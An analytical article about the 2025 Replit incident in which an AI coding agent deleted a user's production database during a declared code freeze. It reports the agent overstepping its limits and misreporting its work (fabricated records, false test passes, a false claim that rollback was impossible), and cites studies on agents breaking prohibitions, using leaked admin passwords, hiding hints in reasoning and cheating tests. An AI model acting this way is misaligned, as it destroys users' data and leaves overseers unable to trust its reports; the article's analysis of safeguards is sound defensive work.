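
The agent can still read live data, for example to investigate a customer's complaint that an order has the wrong date. It does so through a read replica, a copy of the production database that Replit keeps up to date but that accepts no changes. The replica rejects any command to delete data, whereas Lemkin's typed instruction to freeze changes could only make such a command less likely. The replica doesn't protect privacy, since the agent can read customers' records through it. Users can edit live data by hand after turning on a setting, which is off when they open the production database.

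Whether two databases would have entirely prevented the deletion, as SaaStr judged, depends on where the records of the 1,206 executives were stored. Publishing an app usually copies the structure of the development database into production, but not its rows. Real contacts loaded through the workspace go into the development database, where the agent can delete them as easily as before. When first publishing the app, the builder can choose to copy the existing data into production, which creates a second copy that the agent can't reach. Until the app is published, it has no production database. Lemkin was the kind of user who might load real data early, because the app was meant to draw on SaaStr's own contacts.

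### What happens when a user publishes

Structural changes have to reach the production database somehow, or a new version of the app would look for columns that don't exist there. Replit carries them over during publishing, roughly as follows:

1. A program compares the schemas of the two databases.
2. It works out the instructions that would make the production schema match the development one, flags those that could remove data and asks about possible renames.
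3. It tries the instructions on a temporary copy of the production database.
4. The user can open a preview, in which the new version of the app runs on the altered copy.
5. If the user approves, Replit applies the instructions to the production database, sometimes stopping the app briefly while it does so.

The program is drizzle-kit, which also runs the push command. According to Drizzle, an ordinary push applies its changes as soon as it has generated them. Replit adapted the tool to run when the user publishes, and added the test and the approval before the changes are applied. The method works for apps in any programming language, according to Plushcap's summary of Thom's article.

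The same summary calls the approach "deterministic", meaning that the same two schemas always produce the same instructions. A language model might write a different migration each time, and one of them might empty a table. The agent still sets the development schema, but ordinary software works out how to make the live schema match it. That seems a good division of labour. The builder also doesn't have to record each change during development, because the software uses only the difference between the schemas at the time of publishing.

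According to Replit, publishing does not copy some parts of a database, including functions, triggers and access permissions. A trigger is an action that the database performs automatically when a row changes. If the agent created a trigger in development to record deleted customers, it would work in tests there but be missing from the live app.

### A renamed column

Because the program sees only the two end states, it cannot know how the agent got from one to the other, and this matters most when something changes its name. Suppose that the production database has a table of 1,206 executives with a column called "company". While building a new feature, the agent renames the column "employer" in the development database. At publishing, the program finds "company" only in production and "employer" only in development. One explanation is a rename, which needs a single instruction:

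```sql
ALTER TABLE executives RENAME COLUMN company TO employer;
```

The other is that the agent removed one column and added an unrelated one:

```sql
ALTER TABLE executives DROP COLUMN company;
ALTER TABLE executives ADD COLUMN employer text;
```

Renaming a column and replacing it with a new one both leave the production schema identical to the development schema. Renaming keeps the companies of all 1,206 executives, now under "employer". If the column is replaced, the table still has 1,206 rows, but the "employer" field is blank in every one. Replit therefore asks during publishing whether the change was a rename, and warns that if the user does not confirm it, "the data is dropped".

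A programmer could answer the question easily, but a vibe coder may not know that the column exists, because the agent named it and later renamed it while handling another request. Someone who had asked only for a page listing each person's past jobs would have to decide whether "employer" is a new column or an old one renamed. The user could catch a wrong answer by opening the preview and looking at a page that shows employers. Checking the number of executives wouldn't help, because it would still be correct. If the agent had made the new column required, the database could not add it to rows that had no value for it, and the test on the copy would fail before any harm was done. A user who noticed the blank fields after publishing could restore the production database to an earlier point, by default up to seven days back.

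Other changes cause trouble because the program does too little. In *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a thread from November 2025, a user who had worked with databases since 1989 wanted to turn a free-text field into one with a fixed list of permitted values. In Lemkin's app, that might mean replacing "VP Sales", "VP of Sales" and "Sales VP" with a single title. Normally an engineer would write a script that converts the old entries and changes the field in one step. The user couldn't find a way to run such a script during publishing and expected the change to break the data. Replit lists type changes among those that need care because they can fail if existing values don't convert, though a failed publication is much better than 1,206 wrong titles.

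The comparison may also be wrong. In *I need a manual refresh/clear from Replit engineer*, a user reported that during publishing, Replit proposed removing a column from each of three live tables, although all three columns existed in development. The columns held keys that stop the app from recording the same transaction twice. The user, who had been waiting nine days for Replit's support staff, blamed an outdated stored copy of the schema. That diagnosis may be wrong, because a mix-up between databases would produce the same symptom. The warning showed the user the proposed deletions, and the user didn't approve them.

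### The rollout

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | Replit announces the separation |
| 21 July 2025 | Beta version for new apps |
| 1 August 2025 | Replit lists a new database pane among its changes |
| 4 December 2025 | New development databases run on Replit's own system, Helium, instead of Neon |
| 8 June 2026 | Replit shuts down old databases that several apps shared |

Owners of existing apps, who were more likely to have live data, had to wait for separate databases. Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025) announced the new pane, and around then some owners became alarmed. In *Development Database?*, one of them wrote that the label "Development Database" had appeared above data belonging to real users and that no production database was shown. Another user explained that Replit had changed the display first and would split the databases of existing apps later. The label was fairly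 accurate, since the agent could still change anything in that database.

A forum user reported that Replit's documentation still described production databases as a beta feature in November 2025. In December, Replit moved from Neon to Helium, but production databases stayed with Neon, according to Replit's *Production Databases*. A Neon database had a connection string that worked from anywhere, so anyone who got hold of it could change the data, whereas a Helium database is reachable only from inside its own app. A remix now also gets its own copy of the data.

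Apps with an older Neon development database get a separate production database only if their owners turn on "Create production database" in the publishing settings, while apps on Helium get one automatically. In *How to get PRODUCTION database?*, the owner of a workplace app built in July 2025 asked where to find one, and another user pointed to a checkbox under the advanced settings. An optional switch is a weak safeguard for people who don't know that their test and live data share a database.

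Replit is also moving older development databases to Helium automatically, the first time someone opens the app in the editor. A running app that nobody has opened in the editor could therefore still be on the old design, but no agent would be working on it. The risk would come when its owner returned to make a change, which is when the automatic move should happen. If the move fails, Replit skips it and tries again the next time. According to Replit's *Database Upgrade*, the company usually leaves the production databases of published apps alone.

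The shutdown of 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion, applied to databases that remixed apps had shared with their originals. Replit told the owners to move their data before then or risk downtime and permanent data loss. In the harder cases, customers who had been promised that they needed no coding skill had to compare two connection strings, export the old database by typing a command, delete a stored password, import the data and publish again. Replit also warned that copying development data into production overwrites the existing data.

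### The claim that the agent cannot modify live data

The spokesperson's claim that the agent could not modify production data "under any circumstance" is right about direct commands if the app is on the new design and Replit manages its production database. The agent's DATABASE_URL points to the test data, and the agent can only read the live data. But changes that start with the agent can still reach live data in several other ways.

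The first is an approved migration. In the same note, Replit writes that the agent "is not able to modify the production database" and that publishing applies the agent's structural changes to it. Both statements are true, because the agent designs the change and the user authorises it. But if the change removes a column, the customer's data in that column is lost, whoever authorised it. The approval is a safeguard for people who understand what they are approving.

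Replit has since made it possible to publish without that kind of attention. In *Replit Monitoring Agent*, Cortright (2026) announced in October an agent that investigates faults in published apps, repairs them and, if the user has turned on auto-publish, publishes the repairs. Cortright doesn't specify whether a repair may include a migration. If it may, the user's only approval of that migration could be a setting chosen weeks earlier.

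The agent also writes the published app's code, which has full access to the production database so that the app can save data. For example, the agent might write a start-up routine that empties a table and fills it with sample companies, as is common in testing. In the workspace, the routine affects only test data. In the published app, DATABASE_URL points to the production database, so the same routine replaces the real companies with samples. The schema comparison would not catch this because the tables keep the same structure. One user in the November thread had deliberately set up a similar script, which applied the user's own migrations to the production database whenever the published app started. A preview could expose a destructive routine, but it is optional.

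The widest gap is in databases outside Replit, which the spokesperson had left developers to secure. A user who connects an app to Supabase, another company that hosts databases, typically stores the connection string among the app's "Secrets", which Replit notes the agent can check. If the string permits deletion, the agent can delete the data. This affects some of the most careful customers, who rented a second database before July 2025 to protect their live data but then gave the agent its password. They can avoid this by storing only a test database's password in the workspace and entering the live one in the published app's settings. Digital Watch reported in July 2025 that Replit planned to extend the separation to secrets, log-ins and stored files.

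An agent that has the passwords to both databases can also confuse them. A user with an additional connection variable reported in *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture* that the agent had mixed up development and production, even though its standing instructions described the arrangement in detail. It had written to the test database by mistake, which was harmless. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5, on another platform, had mistaken a live environment for a test one and destroyed its database, and that backups restored only part of the data. The separation is evidently still necessary with better models.

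A user can also give the agent access by accident. Replit's settings show the production connection string in two places, and Replit advises against pasting it into a chat. A user frustrated by a bug might paste it anyway, and the agent could then probably connect with the same permissions as the published app. Replit lets users replace the password afterwards.

Finally, some apps still use the old design. Even in the version of its guide written after the June 2026 shutdown, Replit explains how to recognise an app whose development and production databases may be the same. Apps that still share one database have the same setup as Lemkin's did, so the spokesperson's claim is false for them.

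Replit could have said only that the agent cannot run commands directly on a separate production database that Replit manages, which would have been accurate and still useful to customers. The broader wording could lead people to stop keeping their own copies.

### Reports of lost data since July 2025

Users have continued to report losses on Replit's forum, usually with too little detail to tell which database design they were using. In *Agent deleted data from a paying customer!*, an undated thread probably from early 2026, one user wrote that the agent had deleted a customer's database twice, the second time after being told never to do it again. The user had waited 24 hours for support and feared that the period for restoring the data would run out. Another user suspected that the app was using its development database for live data, perhaps by accident. That would explain how the agent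 could reach the data, and would make the original setup the same as Lemkin's.

In *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone*, a thread last active in November 2025, the agent had just created another database for the user when it reported that all the earlier documents and conversations appeared to have been lost in a migration. The agent may have been wrong, since a new database is always empty and the old one may have been intact. The user had copies elsewhere and took the episode calmly, but asked whether Replit now had safeguards against this.

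*Replit-managed Neon DB locked out after agent ran ALTER ROLE* (contact1576, 2026), posted on 2 April 2026, comes closest to contradicting Replit's claim. Its full title adds that the app had been down for more than ten hours. ALTER ROLE changes the password or rights of a database account, so careless use of it can shut out the app. New development databases had been on Helium for four months by then, so this one was either a production database or an older database from Neon. If it was a separate production database, the agent had somehow obtained more than read access. But the title would fit an older database used for both development and production equally well, and contact1576 later deleted the post's text. None of these reports clearly shows an agent changing a separate production database directly.

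## The code freeze and the planning mode

Lemkin told the agent about the code freeze in chat messages and in the line of replit.md that forbade changes without permission. The model received both as text, along with his earlier requests, Replit's own instructions, the app's code and the output of earlier commands. Some of that text gave the model reasons to make changes. An error message, for example, is a reason to repair something, which usually means changing it. Training makes a model give extra weight to a user's prohibitions, but strong enough reasons to make a change can still outweigh them.

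### Instructions and permissions

The code freeze did not change the software around the model. The agent could still edit files and run commands, and the password in DATABASE_URL still allowed it to delete data. When the model produced the command that destroyed the data, Replit's software ran it, as it would have before the freeze.

A permission takes effect after the model has made its choice. Suppose that the agent's database account could read the table of executives but not change it:

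1. The model produces a command to delete every row.
2. The software sends the command to the database.
3. The database looks up the account's rights, finds no right to delete and returns an error.
4. The 1,206 rows stay where they are, and the model receives the error as more text.

The database never sees the conversation, so it doesn't matter whether the model forgot the freeze, misread it or decided that an exception applied. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on reconstructing losses caused by AI, draws this distinction in Lemkin's case: the agent could reach production data from a development session, so the limit on it was "not technically enforced". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) has a shorter version: "Authority, not instruction, defines blast radius." (Blast radius is an engineers' term for how much damage one mistake can do.)

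Revoking the agent's permission to delete rows would not have blocked "npm run db:push", because that command can drop whole tables. In PostgreSQL, the database system Replit uses, an account that owns a table can always drop it, so preventing this would require giving the agent an account that owns no tables.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested restricted accounts with six small open models on eight database systems. The accounts, which mostly followed the vendors' advice, stopped agents from dropping tables but on most systems still let them delete rows. On PostgreSQL, the restriction hardly changed how often agents destroyed original rows. In one task, agents tried to get around the restriction by guessing at administrator accounts in 127 of 288 trials, and the database refused them every time. But in 24 of 4,032 trials in the main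 experiment, an agent used an administrator's password that the researchers had left in a table. A freeze based on permissions therefore also requires keeping passwords for more privileged accounts out of the agent's reach.

Instructions can also fail in long projects because language models use early text less reliably as a conversation grows. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes this problem in agents that move a robot arm. A rule about an obstacle appears near the start of the conversation, and the arm may not approach the obstacle until tens of thousands of tokens later. Using a stronger model did not remove the problem. The remedy was to store the obstacle's position outside the conversation and check each route against it before the arm moved.

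### The chance of at least one breach

An illustrative calculation shows how a small failure rate adds up. Suppose that an agent breaks a rule in 1 of every 1,000 actions, and that each action is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through 500 actions without a breach is 0.999 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 61 per cent. So:

P(at least one breach) = 1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

After 2,000 actions, the chance of a breach is about 86 per cent. An agent ten times as reliable would still have a 5 per cent chance of a breach in 500 actions.

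In practice, an agent's actions are not independent, which can raise or lower the chance that a session contains a breach. An agent that has misread a freeze will probably keep misreading it, so breaches cluster. At a rate of 1 breach per 1,000 actions, a session of 500 actions contains 0.5 breaches on average. If breaches always came ten at a time, only 5% of sessions would have any, compared with 39% if actions were independent.

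The rate also depends on the situation. An agent can't break a freeze by reading a file, but it almost has to break one to make a repair that needs a new column. An average taken mostly from harmless actions would greatly understate the risk during such a repair. The rate may also rise during a session. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents broke their standing instructions more over time when their environment contained pressure to do so, such as appeals to security. The number of steps had a much less consistent effect.

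### How often agents break explicit prohibitions

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) recreated the Replit incident in a closed test environment. The agent's standing instructions declared a code freeze, and the user then reported that the search for executives was broken. According to a file in the project, tests and production shared a database. The tests began by recreating the table of executives, so an agent that ran them to check its fix wiped 1,206 records. In a control version, the tests used a temporary database.

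The researchers ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The agents wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. An agent could wipe the records without knowingly defying the order, because running tests does not look like making a change.

The researchers' reconstruction involves some guesswork. Lemkin's agent named a push command rather than a test run, and his full prompts are missing. But two days later he found that Replit could not guarantee it would run a unit test without deleting a database, so the reconstruction is at least plausible.

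Wang and colleagues also examined 208 harmful sessions from their full set of 108 reconstructions, which covers many incidents besides Replit's. They returned each session to the first harmful step and let the same model choose again several times. Only 14 were slips that the model seldom repeated. This is evidence against treating breaches as independent accidents, because an agent that makes a harmful choice will often make it again in the same situation.

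Repeating a rule did not help much. On the reconstructions where each model had failed most often, restating the rule in the user's message lowered the share of sessions in which agents caused harm from 85–98 per cent to 67–80 per cent. If this holds for Replit's agent, Lemkin's eleven warnings were unlikely to be enough. A note naming both the danger and its consequence, such as that the tests would drop the production database, worked better. It cut harm to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but other models still caused harm in up to 62 per cent of sessions.

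When a simulated user had to confirm risky actions, none of the five models caused harm in 27 sessions each. This test shows confirmation at its best, because the simulated user never approved anything that the task had not asked for. But GPT-5.6-luna finished a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than without any defence (94 of 234).

Commercial coding agents did better on the Replit reconstruction. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code each ran it three times with their approval prompts switched off, and both asked for permission because of the freeze instead of wiping the data. The result is encouraging, but six sessions are too few to rule out occasional failures, since an agent that failed one time in ten would still pass all six slightly more than half the time.

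*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied more directly how agents knowingly break rules. It tested twelve open models, over 13,968 runs, on 97 office scenarios in which an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule, for example by deleting mailboxes that the organisation had to keep for a court case. In some runs the agent could stop at any time, while in others it was told to finish the task and the software sent it back to work up to six times.

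| Where the rule was | Rule broken, agent free to stop | Rule broken, agent told to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% of runs | 8.5% of runs |
| In an internal document | 32.2% of runs | 43.6% of runs |

Lemkin stated his freeze himself, so the first row fits his case better. In the scenarios about destroying data, pressure to finish raised the rate at which agents broke a user's rule from 2.7 to 9.2 per cent. The second row is a warning to companies that keep their freeze dates in a handbook. The agents had nearly always seen the rule there before they broke it, and in 87 of the 98 breaches that the researchers examined closely, the agent had written the rule down first.

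These figures measure what happens when a request conflicts with a freeze, which may well have happened to Lemkin. They are not rates for ordinary work, because the task conflicted with the rule in every scenario. Results varied widely between models. Under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 never broke a rule stated by the user, while Gemma 4 26B broke one in 23 per cent of runs.

Wang and colleagues found, by contrast, that the choice of model explained only 2 per cent of the variation in harm, probably because most of their agents failed to notice a danger. All five models failed in this way, whereas obeying a known rule depends more on training. In their eight reconstructions of incidents where an agent had disregarded an explicit order, the two OpenAI models caused no harm, while the other three caused harm in 23 to 30 per cent of sessions. The two studies tested only one of the models that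 Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists as added to Replit in September and October, Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 63 of the reconstructions, it caused harm in 12 per cent of sessions, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for the five other models. Newer models may obey more often, but a freeze that relied on their obedience could still fail in some sessions.

### Plan Mode

Replit announced Plan Mode on 5 September 2025, seven weeks after the deletion. In this mode, the agent answers questions, discusses approaches and draws up an ordered list of tasks, which it can later carry out in Build mode, the new name for its ordinary mode. According to Replit's user guide *Plan Mode*, as it stood in May 2026, the agent does not modify the app's code or data while planning. Tessl, a developer tools company, reported that Anthropic had already added a plan mode to Claude Code in June 2025,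 a month before the deletion.

The user can leave the mode with one click. In the May 2026 version, selecting "Start building" approved the plan and switched the agent to Build mode. As of November 2026, according to Replit's *plan mode*, the user can turn off a Plan toggle or approve the plan with "Build here" or "Build in background".

Replit's guides do not explain how it prevents the agent from making changes in planning mode. The software could withhold the tools that edit files and change data, and refuse any such command the model still produced. Or it could only instruct the model to plan and change nothing, which would be the same kind of limit as Lemkin's freeze. A user could not tell from the chat window which method Replit used unless the agent broke the rule.

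Other accounts don't settle the matter. When the mode launched, Tessl called it "read-only" but didn't describe a mechanism. A user on Replit's forum wrote in the thread *New agent Build & Plan modes* that, according to the documentation, the mode was not fully guaranteed to prevent code changes, and concluded it was too dangerous to use. But the user was relying partly on answers from the agent, which had also described planning as free. According to Replit's later guides, the company charges for planning, so the agent may have been wrong on both points.

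More recently, Replit has also described planning that depends on an instruction. According to Replit's *plan vs build mode*, as it stood in November 2026, the agent can plan "without a separate mode", and users should tell it explicitly if they want a plan without implementation. In June, Replit's planning advice was still to select the toggle. The two November guides conflict, and Replit may be phasing the toggle out. If so, a user who wants the agent to change nothing will again have to rely on it to follow a typed instruction.

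### Lemkin's objection

SaaStr doubted from the start that a planning mode would enforce a freeze, and it was right about Plan Mode itself. The mode applies to one conversation and stops all building there. Teammates can start their own conversations with the agent in the same project, and the user can turn the mode off at any time. Lemkin wanted the app to stay unchanged while he kept working.

By late 2026, Replit offers much of what a code freeze provides by means other than Plan Mode. The published code changes only when someone publishes, and with separate databases the agent cannot directly alter the live data. Within the project, "Build in background" has the agent work on a separate task, and by default its changes wait until the user reviews and applies them. The main version then stays unchanged while the agent works, but only if the user consistently chooses this option over the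 "Build here" button next to it and leaves off a setting that applies background changes automatically.

### The requirements of a real freeze

A code freeze that did not depend on the model following instructions would have to remove the agent's write access, block publishing and stay in place until the owner lifted it.

| Requirement | What Replit offers in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No write access to live data | Yes, if Replit manages a separate production database for the app |
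| No write access to the project | In part: background changes wait for review, but the main version has no documented lock |
| No publishing | No documented freeze; Enterprise administrators can restrict some kinds of publishing |
| Owner's approval to lift it | Enterprise only, for a few kinds of request |

Replit's index of its features, as of October 2026, lists no page on freezing an app or locking a file. A publishing lock would have to be in the publishing system itself, because disabling the button in the editor would now leave two other ways to publish. Since September, according to Releasebot, users have been able to publish from other companies' AI tools on their own computers. Replit's Monitoring Agent can also publish its own repairs if the user allows it.

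The Enterprise controls mostly serve other purposes. Administrators can ban public apps and require private ones, which limits who can open a published app but doesn't stop a new version from replacing the old one. A company could improvise a freeze by changing its builders to viewers and requiring approval before they become members again, but the builders couldn't do any other work in the meantime. Replit added these access requests in September 2026 and leaves them off by default.

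Lemkin was building alone, so he was both the user and the owner. Requiring his approval would still have been useful if he had to give it through a control that the agent could not operate. The order was instead a line in replit.md, a project file that the agent could edit. The agent ignored the order, and could presumably have deleted it.

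## The agent's false statements

Lemkin accused the agent of lying, and most headlines repeated the word. He used it for several kinds of statement, which this section covers separately because the agent had different information available for each.

| Statement | When the agent made it | Was it false? |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional people, fake reports and false test results | From about 13 July, mostly before the deletion | Yes, by Lemkin's account |
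| A rollback was impossible | After the deletion | Yes, because the rollback worked |
| It "panicked" on seeing empty query results | After the deletion, under questioning | The screenshots can't settle it |
| The damage rated 95 out of 100 | After the deletion, at Lemkin's request | There is no correct figure to compare it with |

### Invented data and test results

Programmers often invent records for ordinary reasons. A page that matches founders with vice-presidents looks broken if its query returns nothing, so a programmer fills it with sample people while building it and removes them later. An agent can add samples with one command, and the page then looks finished. This harms the user if the agent doesn't say that the people are made up, or mixes them with real ones.

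A small example appears in *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone*, where the agent reported that even the table of users was empty, "which I've now restored with a default user". It had created a new record, but "restored" implied that it had recovered an old one.

A false test result can have at least three causes. The agent may never have run the test. It may have run the test, received a failure and reported a pass. Or the test may have passed because it checked too little. For example, a test that checks only whether a page opens will pass even if the database contains no executives. The agent reports the opposite of the result it received only in the second case.

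Lemkin's posts don't show which of these happened. Athrappully quotes him as writing, in the thread about the deletion, that the agent "lied again in our unit tests, claiming they passed", and that he caught it when the batch processing failed. But a test that never touches the real records can pass even when a batch job fails.

### The order of events

Several headlines imply that the agent invented people to hide the missing data, and a reader could easily conclude that it had replaced 1,206 real executives with 4,000 fictional ones. Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) puts the invention after the deletion and adds that the agent lied "to cover its tracks". SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) gives the same impression.

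The dates suggest that the agent began inventing data before it deleted the database, and so not to cover up the deletion. Gil dates the first invented people to Day 4, 13 July, although his article's subtitle also mentions a cover-up. He adds that on Day 7 the agent admitted to being "lazy and deceptive". Lemkin's Day 8 complaint about fake data, fake reports and the unit test concerns bugs. heise online also places the fake data before the message that the database "appears empty".

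The figure of 4,000 comes from the LinkedIn video, which neither Cybernews nor The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) dates. Lemkin's remarks in the video offer a clue to its date. He mentions 80 hours of vibe coding and a weekend of being lied to, and says of the agent, "It finally admitted it lied on purpose." SaaStr attributes almost the same remarks to him in its recap of a podcast episode, 20VC's *Windsurf x Google x Cognition* (2025). According to a listing, 20VC (2025) posted the video version of the episode at 13:59 UTC on 17 July, about 7 a.m. in California.

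The deletion came later. In a post of 18 July that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that he and the agent had rewritten the app's core pages by the end of the previous day. He continued, "And then -- it deleted our production database." If the LinkedIn video is a clip from the podcast or dates from the same days, both the 4,000 fictional people and the admission of lying on purpose predate the deletion.

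SaaStr's undated recap also mentions, outside any quotation, that the agent deleted Lemkin's entire database, which doesn't fit the timeline in the other reports. SaaStr may have written the recap after 18 July and included the news, or there may have been an earlier deletion that the other reports don't mention. A recap written after 18 July seems more likely, because Lemkin treats the deletion as a new disaster in his posts.

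The fictional people therefore almost certainly came before the deletion, and Lemkin himself said the fake data covered up bugs. The test report in the deletion thread is more likely to have hidden the loss. Lemkin wrote there that the agent "hid and lied about it", and a false report that the test had passed would have delayed his discovery. But without the time of the test, we can't tell whether the agent reported the pass before or after the data disappeared.

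### The claim that rollback was impossible

After the deletion, the agent wrote that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. According to heise online, it also told Lemkin that no automatic backups existed. The successful rollback disproved all three claims.

The first claim was a reasonable guess for a model without Replit's documentation. The version control tools most programmers use leave the database unchanged when they restore an earlier version of the code. A model trained on a lot of writing about those tools would tend to produce the same answer about Replit, even though Replit's rollback could also restore the database.

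The claim about the destroyed versions is harder to excuse. It describes an event in Lemkin's project, which the agent could have known about only by checking the stored copies or a record of them. The agent mentioned no such check in the reported messages. This claim also made the first one more convincing, because a user who doubts a general statement about a product may still believe a specific report that the copies are gone.

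80 Level quotes Lemkin asking afterwards why Replit had "lied" and why it did not know how its own feature worked. The second is the better question, since a model that lacks accurate information about a feature can describe it wrongly without any intent to deceive.

### The confession and the score

In its first reported message about the loss, the agent did not admit to deleting the data. It wrote that the system had worked when Lemkin last logged in and that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data". Lemkin later complained in SaaStr's recap of another podcast that the agent had used the passive voice to hide what it did. The agent did avoid naming a culprit, but its wording was accurate if it had no record of the deletion in the text it was working from.

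According to Tom's Hardware, the agent admitted the deletion after Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" It answered yes and repeated nearly every part of the question. A truthful answer could have done the same, so the repetition alone proves little. The details the agent added are more informative.

Landymore also quotes the agent as saying that it had "panicked instead of thinking", that it had destroyed months of work, and that the result was "catastrophic beyond measure". The claim about months of work was false, because the experiment was nine days old. Nothing in the screenshots could confirm that the agent panicked, because panic is a mental state. People who break something at work often say they panicked, so the word is common in the kind of text that models learn to write apologies from.

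Some details of the confession are probably accurate. The Drizzle tool does print "No changes detected", and the agent correctly quoted the rule in replit.md. A model can copy such details from text it has already received, but the reason for the agent's choice was not written down anywhere, so the agent had to compose one. The confession is convincing because readers who check the copied details will find them correct.

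If an earlier command had emptied the database, the agent also confessed to the wrong act. Lemkin assumed in his question that the agent was to blame and gave it no reason to consider other explanations.

Lemkin also asked the agent to rate the severity of what it had done on a scale of 100, and it gave 95. He had not defined the scale, so the rating has no clear meaning. If 100 is the permanent loss of a working company's records, 95 is far too high for a demo app whose data was recovered within two days, although the agent was still treating the loss as permanent when it gave the rating. A 95 also leaves little room for more serious incidents, and Lemkin himself wrote on 22 July that the episode would have been much worse at a bigger company.

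### Deception, ignorance or a story to fit the question

The accusation of deliberate deception relies heavily on the agent's admission that it "lied on purpose". This argument is circular, because if the agent's statements are unreliable, so is that admission. And if the dating above is right, the admission referred to the first weekend and cannot be evidence about the rollback.

In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke infers from Lemkin's posts that he kept pressing the agent about its mistakes until it agreed that it had made everything up. Goedecke more or less acknowledges that this is a guess, but the exchange about the deletion followed the same pattern.

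The possible explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate deception | False statements contradict information the agent has, and hide its failures | Possibly the test reports; poorly the rollback claim |
| A confident guess | Errors occur where the agent lacks facts, and stop when it receives them | Well for the rollback; poorly for a test it had run |
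| A story to fit the question | The account changes with the wording and tone of the question | Well for the panic and the score |

Deception is a poor explanation for the rollback claim because the claim made the agent's conduct look worse. An agent trying to hide or minimise the damage would have restored the data, or at least told Lemkin that he could. It also had no reason to exaggerate nine days of work into months. An agent could exaggerate its guilt to seem sincere, but by that reasoning almost any statement would count as evidence of deception.

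The test reports are more serious. If the agent received a failure and reported a pass, it contradicted information it had, so ignorance can't explain the false report. Whether this was lying depends on whether lying requires an intention to mislead. Either way, the effect was the same for Lemkin, who was trying to tell whether his app worked.

His view changed within days. In SaaStr's second recap, he described Claude as "a heat-seeking missile to make you happy" and said it speaks truthfully about facts it has made up. He also suggested that the model tries when asked once, begins to cheat when asked twice, and invents things when asked a third time. SaaStr adds that Anthropic's own papers document this behaviour, but doesn't name one.

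Repetition may explain only part of this sequence. Users ask a third time only if the first two attempts failed, so third requests contain an unusually large share of tasks that the agent can't do. The agent would invent more on those tasks even if repetition had no effect. Separating the effect of repetition from that of difficulty would require repeating requests for easy tasks as well.

Goedecke expects things to get worse for a different reason. A model continues the text it receives, so a conversation full of mistakes and grovelling makes another mistake more likely. By the time of the deletion, the agent had already admitted to deception and written an apology that Lemkin called half true. This explanation is plausible, but Goedecke offers no experiment, and Lemkin's bugs may simply have become harder to fix as the app grew.

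Lemkin's screenshots can show what the agent wrote and, where he included them, the questions it was answering. They cannot show what the software had just returned to the agent, so they cannot establish whether a false statement was a guess or contradicted information the agent already had. With the complete conversation, which Lemkin did not post, an engineer could resume from the point just after the deletion and ask the model several times, in neutral words, what had happened to the data. If it mentioned panic only when the question contained an accusation, the panic was part of a story it made up in response to the accusation.

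### Research on models' accounts of themselves

Experiments from 2025 support some caution about any model's explanation of its own behaviour. In the clearest example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the calculations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One group of calculations estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it instead described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one. That explanation came from other people's accounts of addition.

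Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models' explanations on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

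In a second experiment, models were trained in settings where a scoring flaw rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in under 2 per cent of their explanations. These models wrote their reasoning before answering, whereas Lemkin's agent explained itself afterwards and to an angry user, so there is little reason to expect its account to be more complete than theirs.

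Models' reports about themselves can sometimes be informative, however. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) artificially activated a concept inside a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the most favourable settings. In another test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also planted the matching concept in the model's earlier processing, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. A model's account of its intentions can therefore draw on its internal state and still include an invented reason.

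Studies of how agents report their own work are closer to Lemkin's complaint about the tests. *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* (Chowdhury et al., 2025), from the research organisation Transluce, examined an early version of an OpenAI model that could not run code. The model still often described running programs, sometimes on its own laptop. When users pointed out that a result was wrong, it tended to defend the false account by inventing further details, such as a copying error. The claim by Replit's agent that it had destroyed every version of the database is similar because it supports one false statement with an event that did not happen.

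A passing test may also mislead. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time on one version. An agent that cheats this way can truthfully report "all tests passed" even though the software doesn't do what the user asked for.

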